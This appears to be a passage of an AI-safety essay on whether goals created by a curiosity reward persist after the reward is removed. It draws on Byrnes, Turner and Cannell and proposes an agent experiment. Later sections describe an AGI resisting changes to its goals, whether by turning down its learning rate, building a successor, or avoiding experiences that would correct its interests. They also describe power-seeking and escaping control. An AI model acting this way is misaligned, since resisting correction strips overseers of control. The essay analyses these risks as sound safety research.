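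These preferences did outlast the reward that had created them. But blue diamonds didn't appear in the second stage, so the agent never reached one without being rewarded. In this it resembled Allport's banker, who longs for the sea but never goes back. The blue diamond had also never been a means, because the agent was rewarded for reaching it.

Brown and Young's equations suggest that training on red crosses alone changes the value of other objects only to the extent that the agent treats them as similar to red crosses. If the old goal also appears as a decoy, a further term lowers its value in proportion to how often the agent chooses it. This correction therefore weakens as the agent stops choosing the old goal, much as the value of number theory stayed at 0.47 when the machine switched to something else.

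Their results also show an effect much like blocking. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more. Because colour already led it to the new goal, it cared much less about crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses.

### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment that gave an agent a curiosity reward, removed the reward, and measured whether the agent still preferred what it had been curious about. Such an experiment looks feasible with small agents.

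An experiment could train agents to deliver parcels in a simulated building with two side rooms, A and B, containing equally rich puzzles that don't help with deliveries. During early training, half the agents would receive a curiosity bonus while exploring room A, and the other half while exploring room B. If each group later preferred the room where it had received the bonus, differences between the rooms couldn't explain the preference. Control agents should see the same puzzles without a bonus, to test whether familiarity alone creates a preference.

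The researchers then remove the bonus. Some copies of each agent should get a reward of 0 in the rooms and keep learning, some should get no signal at all, and some should have their values frozen, because these cases may turn out very differently.

The first test should come before the agent has made any unrewarded visits. To rule out habit, it should require an unfamiliar action, such as pulling a new lever to open the room. Each visit should also delay a delivery, so that the researchers can lengthen the delay until the agent stops visiting. This would measure how strong the preference is, which matters for premise 5. The agent should then visit the room many times without reward, and later face the same choice in a new building, to check whether a faded preference returns.

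A version of the experiment with keys would test whether a means had become an end. If the agent had needed keys to enter its favourite room, the researchers could remove the door as well as the bonus and see whether the agent kept collecting keys.

Behaviour alone might not show why an agent persists with an action after its outcome has lost value. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) outlines a devaluation test for a language-model agent and warns that the agent could persist because its record of which action leads to which outcome is weak, or because a cue triggers the action too strongly. The paper proposes intervening inside the agent to distinguish these causes. In the parcel experiment, researchers would likewise need to check that the agent no longer expected a bonus in the room.

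If the agent wanted the room only for the bonus, its preference should disappear as soon as it stopped expecting one. Under slow extinction, the preference would decline with each unrewarded visit. Under functional autonomy, in Allport's strong sense, it would level off above the control agents' preference and stay there through thousands of visits, with no other reward to sustain it.

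## How far the human cases carry over to an AGI

Until someone runs an experiment like that, predictions about a curious AGI have to rest mostly on evidence from people, animals and small video-game agents. People are the closest match in intelligence, but an AGI's designers could do things to it that nobody can do to a human scientist, and the AGI might do such things to itself.

### A reward that someone can switch off

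As far as anyone knows, people keep their innate drives for life, so the reward that produced a healthy chemist's love of chemistry has never stopped reinforcing it. If the love depends on that reinforcement, a machine that lost its curiosity reward would lose interest sooner than a chemist does. The human cases would then make curiosity goal drift look more durable than it is.

In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021), Byrnes imagines an all-powerful alien deleting a man's desire for admiration, a different drive from curiosity. The next time the man's joke makes all his friends laugh, he feels nothing, and after a few more jokes he stops telling them. Later he stops wanting to see those friends. Eventually he stops watching football, which he had followed to fit in without realising it. Byrnes expects changes like these to happen over days, weeks and months.

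If curiosity works the same way, the habits most closely tied to the reward would fade before the indirect ones. A machine might stop looking for puzzles within days but for months still favour the branch of mathematics where it used to find them. Its designers would have trouble spotting the remaining habits because they wouldn't look much like curiosity.

A reader of the essay replied that an agent that plans with a model of the world would see that admiration no longer brings anything and immediately drop both the jokes and the football. Psychologists look for this immediate adjustment to tell whether a mouse in a maze is planning or acting on stored values. Byrnes didn't fully agree with the reader, because "model-based" covers many kinds of agent. The rats kept working for a cue after the food paired with it had made them sick, which suggests that stored values can matter even when an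 animal has learned that the outcome is bad.

Byrnes thinks curiosity is dangerous but easier to handle than the rest of alignment, because designers can switch it off, even if the right moment is hard to find. He argues that a machine without curiosity could still learn to notice things it needs to know, which some people worry it would fail to do. In the same way, a chess program doesn't need a built-in reward for keeping its queen, since it learns from experience that losing the queen is usually bad. People already seek information without being curious about it, as when they read an extremely boring book because they need what is in it.

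Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AGI, makes the stronger claim that a capable agent in a complex world needs some *intrinsic motivation*, such as curiosity. He thinks this motivation is also enough to make an agent powerful, but not to make it do what anyone wants. He therefore makes a similar recommendation, that designers use it to start the learning but never leave it as the agent's only or final goal. Cannell groups curiosity with *empowerment*, a reward for being able to affect what happens next. He expects empowerment to keep an agent's attention on the world, so he is less worried than Byrnes that the agent would spend eternity on Rule 110.

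If Cannell is right about empowerment, switching off the curiosity reward may achieve less than it seems to. More influence over the world helps with almost any plan, so a capable agent would still seek it as a means. Cannell warns that most attempts to balance intrinsic motivation against another goal would produce either a weak agent or one that seeks power. That danger could arise even if no means became an end.

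### Rivals that a machine may lack

Hunger, tiredness, affection and the wish for approval compete with a person's passion for a subject, and Byrnes expects an AGI to lack most of them by default. If so, a leftover interest of the same strength would take up more of an AGI's time than a person's. In this respect, the human cases may understate the danger.

But some of these competing motives also support the passion. Darwin's wish for approval drew him towards his friends and family, but it was also one of his reasons for doing science. A machine without that wish would lack a reason to stay with its favourite subject as well as a reason to leave it. Cannell also doubts that bodily drives explain much of what people do, because they are soon satisfied. A hungry scientist, for example, can return to work after eating.

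Fatigue limits how quickly a person can lose an interest. A chemist can do only so many experiments in a week, while a machine that never tires might visit number theory twenty times in a morning. In the earlier calculation, twenty unrewarded visits removed most of the subject's value. An interest that a person would take years to lose might therefore disappear in an afternoon if the machine keeps learning and counts a missing reward as 0.

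This requires the machine to keep returning to its old interest, though, and a strong competing interest could draw it away while much of the old one remained.

Programmers can also deliberately give an agent motives that compete with curiosity. Al-Husaini and Rolf (2022), in *Getting Priorities Right*, address the problem that an agent indulging its curiosity may neglect more urgent needs, such as self-preservation, and they set the agent's priorities with a framework for learning several objectives at once. Self-preservation is a sensible competing motive for a small robot but a poor choice for an AGI. Byrnes calls it "a terrible idea" to give an AGI self-preservation as an end, since such a machine would have a reason to resist being switched off whatever else it wanted.

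Social drives look like safer rivals to curiosity. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers giving an AGI a reward for believing that other people are happy and another for believing that they think well of it. The second, however, might strengthen a love of inquiry. In Byrnes's example, Bob enjoys wine, comes to admire other wine enthusiasts, wants to be someone they would approve of, and ends up proud of being a connoisseur. Byrnes thinks his own scrupulous honesty and urge to explain things grew in a similar way from an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding.

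A machine like this might still love inquiry after its designers had removed the curiosity reward, because inquiry had become part of how it saw itself. This is close to Allport's propriate autonomy, and it has the same weakness as evidence for premise 2, because the reward for approval would remain and could sustain the interest.

Byrnes would welcome an AGI with a lasting love of inquiry. His current favourite plan, which he says he hates and expects to fail, is to build a truth-seeking AGI that works out what to do about dangerous AI and tells people. Its designers would intend it to love inquiry, so premise 5, that leftover goals could compete with the intended ones, wouldn't automatically apply. It might still apply if the machine cared too much about the future, because Byrnes expects that it would then try to escape control and act on its own.

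### Machines that protect their goals

Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he calls this *deliberate incomplete exploration*, which means avoiding a situation because the experience would change what you want. An AGI could do the same, but it would also have more direct methods that people lack, because editing code is much easier than brain surgery. It might turn down its own learning rate, build a successor that updates its desires differently, or give itself a way to inspect each change and undo it.

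The argument that an AGI would want to do this depends on the AGI having goals about the future. Byrnes imagines a man who is years into a project to prevent nuclear war, and making progress, when someone offers him a drug that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. He refuses because he would lose his motivation to work and the project would suffer. He can refuse for this reason even if he values his motivation only as a means of preventing nuclear war.

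An AGI that wanted as many digits of π as possible would have the same reason to protect its interest in π, and it might do so without changing its own code. If a subject loses value only through unrewarded experience, the AGI could leave the calculating to ordinary computers and avoid looking at the results. Experience would then not correct its interest in π, just as it did not correct the longing of Allport's banker.

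This makes the switch-off harder to time. Early in training, an AGI is too incompetent to protect its goals. Later, the designers hope, it will understand and approve of the way they change those goals. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes calls the transition between these stages "a terrifying handoff". A curiosity reward makes the transition harder because the designers can safely switch it off only once the AGI knows enough about itself and the world to seek information as a means to other goals. Much the same knowledge would let the AGI foresee the switch-off, so the period in which it is ready for the change but unable to resist it may be short or nonexistent.

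Byrnes calls resistance a "very strong default" but says it isn't inevitable. An AGI might want to prevent a change and be unable to, or it might have other desires that lead it to accept the change or even seek it out, as people do. Radical teenagers tell their friends to shoot them if they become conservative in old age, but most older people are content with how their values have changed and call it wisdom. Byrnes admits that cynics would call this rationalisation, since nobody can choose not to age. A sceptic could add that people accept these changes because they have never thought hard about preventing them, whereas a far more capable machine might.

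Whether an AGI resists should also depend on the kind of interest its curiosity reward has produced. A machine that just likes working on puzzles has little reason to care whether it will still like them next year. A machine that wants the digits of π computed does have a reason to care, because it has to stay interested to get them. The disarmament campaigner, the human example that worries Byrnes, has this second kind of interest.

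An AGI might even help its designers remove an interest that curiosity created. Byrnes distinguishes between whether an AGI values something and whether it values the fact that it does. An AGI that cares most about solar cells, and notices that number theory keeps distracting it, would have a reason to help get rid of that interest, much as some alcoholics take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. The AGI's tendency to protect its goals may therefore help the designers if curiosity has created only a distraction, though it is dangerous if curiosity has created the AGI's strongest goal.

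For this reason, Byrnes now counts on an AGI to preserve its goals to some extent. Locking in its current values would make it brittle and unable to improve morally as it learns, but if designers let its values change, they can't say what it will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. He leans towards letting them change and trusting the AGI to use foresight to keep the values most important to it, which would work only if those were the right ones.

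### Tracing an interest to its source

A chemist can't look up how much of her love of chemistry comes from curiosity and how much from wanting to please her father. An AGI's designers could look up the sources of its motivation if they gave it a separate value function for each drive, as Byrnes proposed in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*. He compares being able to change an AGI's motivation immediately to being able to steer a car, since no driver would accept wheels that took weeks to respond.

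Dropping curiosity from the total would change how the AGI judged its thoughts, but not which thoughts occurred to it. The man in the alien story would still think of jokes and might sometimes tell one out of habit, but he would find the idea unappealing as soon as he considered it. Byrnes thinks this is probably good enough for safety, because an AGI is most dangerous when it is working out clever new plans, and it would have to judge those plans while making them.

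This difference between people and machines makes the interest more likely to end quickly. It would also let designers set the weight on curiosity to 0 and see what the machine still wants, a test nobody can run on a scientist. Anything it still wanted would have to come from another drive, from usefulness or from habit.

Byrnes estimates that the extra value functions would add only a few per cent to the cost of running the system. But in 2021 he guessed that the idea would matter mainly for AGI safety and wouldn't be very useful in ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward). If so, developers might have little commercial reason to adopt it. Readers pointed him to related methods, including one that lets an agent reassess its options when its rewards change, so the idea doesn't require inventing a new kind of machine.

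### What reward leaves behind

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that trained agents generally don't come to want reward itself. Reward strengthens whatever thinking led up to it, so the agent ends up caring about what that thinking was about. In *shard theory*, which Turner helped develop, an agent's values are many separate influences on its decisions, called shards. Each shard is most active in situations like the ones where reward strengthened it. A machine that had received curiosity rewards for studying π might therefore care about π and not about the reward, in which case removing the reward would give it no reason to stop.

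This is the most direct support for premise 4, the claim that whatever curiosity made attractive could remain a goal. Turner also describes a hopeful version in a 2022 essay that Byrnes cites, in which an AI "gets reflective and smart and able to manage its own value drift". If designers instil good values early, such an AI would preserve them. But the mechanism isn't limited to good values, so it could also protect an early love of π.

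Byrnes agrees with much of this. In a comment on *reward is not enough*, he describes an agent that judges plans by its own learned model of reward, which works much like a goal, while a separate process keeps editing that model. The two views therefore differ more over what happens after the switch-off than over what the machine wants on that day. The interest in π should fade if the editing continues and takes missing rewards into account. But if the editing stops, or the machine stops it, Turner's description could hold for as long as the machine runs.

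Culture and reasoning may also change what people value. A reader commenting on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* points out that people lived alongside slaves for most of history without objecting to slavery. Hardly anyone before the eighteenth century had anything like the general compassion of utilitarians, who count everyone's welfare equally, but some people now feel it viscerally. The reader thinks they absorbed the idea from their culture, extended it by reasoning, and came to value it directly after enough exposure.

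Byrnes thinks culture has to work with drives that people already have. Movements draw on drives such as compassion, spite and curiosity, and nobody campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves because no drive would support it. In his view, people take up the ideas of those they admire because they have an innate drive to do so, and an AGI without that drive might read every book about the joy of science without coming to share that joy.

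If the reader is right, an AGI could still love knowledge after its curiosity was switched off, because it could pick up that love from the books it had read. Culture would be more likely to preserve a general respect for inquiry than a fixation on π, since far more people praise learning than praise the digits of π. Reasoning could also weaken an interest, as when someone decides that a hobby was a waste of time. Cannell similarly expects an AGI that learns from human experience to take its goals from the wide range that people already have. Byrnes replies that an innate reward unlike any human's could lead a machine to want something no person has ever wanted, such as filling the future with as many solar cells as possible.

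### Why Byrnes sets language models aside

Byrnes doesn't think evidence from today's language models transfers to future AI, even though they often follow instructions sensibly and might seem a better guide than misers or rats. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that the competent behaviour of brains comes entirely from reinforcement learning, while that of language models comes largely from imitation.

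A language model learns to predict human text and then produces the text it predicts, so it can write like a helpful person without first acquiring a desire to help. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and distinguishes it from human imitation. Someone who watches a gymnast do a somersault will try one only if they want to. A brain-like AGI would lack the language model's mechanism and would behave helpfully only if its rewards had made helping attractive. By the same argument, the language model that picked up useless keys may have been copying the way people play and write about games, which would make its behavior weak evidence on whether reward can turn a means into an end.

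Byrnes also argued that imitation limits language models, because they can't really work things out beyond what people already know. That claim is out of date, since AI models have solved major open problems in mathematics.

The best reply to Byrnes is that developers now train language models first by imitation and then with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which Byrnes himself expects to matter more over time. The more a model's abilities come from reward, the more it resembles the machines he is worried about. He can't easily explain a model's discoveries by reinforcement learning and also dismiss the model as an imitator. This reply offers limited comfort, because the training that makes language models more relevant also makes them less like the well-behaved imitators that seemed reassuring.

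Researchers could use a language model to test whether a preference created by reward outlasts the reward. They would learn less about what a curiosity reward attaches to in Byrnes's AGI, because a language model already has concepts such as "mathematics" and "understanding" when reinforcement learning begins, while the AGI starts with none. The agents that hoarded keys in the maze game learned from reward, so his objection about imitation doesn't apply to them. However, they are much too simple to foresee a change to their goals.

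If developers start an AGI from a language model, it might never need a curiosity reward, because it would already know a good deal about why exploring is useful.

### Three rival predictions

These differences lead to three predictions about a machine whose designers have cut its curiosity reward. It might keep a general love of inquiry, stay attached to particular subjects, or gradually lose interest in anything it can't use. The parcel-delivery experiment could help distinguish these outcomes if researchers added a third room of unfamiliar puzzles, as rich as those in the other two rooms and just as useless for deliveries.

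| Prediction | Enters the unfamiliar room soon after the cut? | Prefers its old favourite room? | Still goes after thousands of unrewarded visits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General love of inquiry | Yes | Not especially | Yes |
| Attachment to particular subjects | Rarely | Yes | Yes, to the old room |
| Fading interest | Perhaps at first | Perhaps at first | No |

A general love of inquiry is most likely after broad training. In the earlier calculation, a machine that had studied ten subjects already placed most of the value on finding patterns, and an AGI would presumably study far more. Pride or culture could help sustain a general love of inquiry if the AGI had drives that responded to them.

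The machine is more likely to become attached to particular subjects if it spends a long time on one of them early, before it has learned a broader concept that could share the credit for the reward. Shard theory also suggests this, because it ties values to the situations in which they formed. Byrnes's π machine is an extreme example of such attachment.

The simplest learning rule predicts that an interest will fade if missing rewards count as 0 and the machine keeps meeting the subject. A faded interest needn't make the machine less capable. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a mind that notices how often odd bits of information have turned out to be valuable and seeks more of them without passion. It might investigate a mysterious squawk every time, but a discoloured patch of ground only when doing so took little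 effort. An observer could mistake this for a love of inquiry, so the researchers would need to make sure the machine knew the puzzles were useless.

An AGI's broad training seems more likely to produce a general liking for discovery than an attachment to π. An AGI that likes discovery in general can find something to enjoy in almost any project, including the solar cells. But if an attachment to π did form and became a goal about how many digits should exist, the AGI would have a stronger reason to resist its designers, because it would have a reason to stop anyone from removing that goal.
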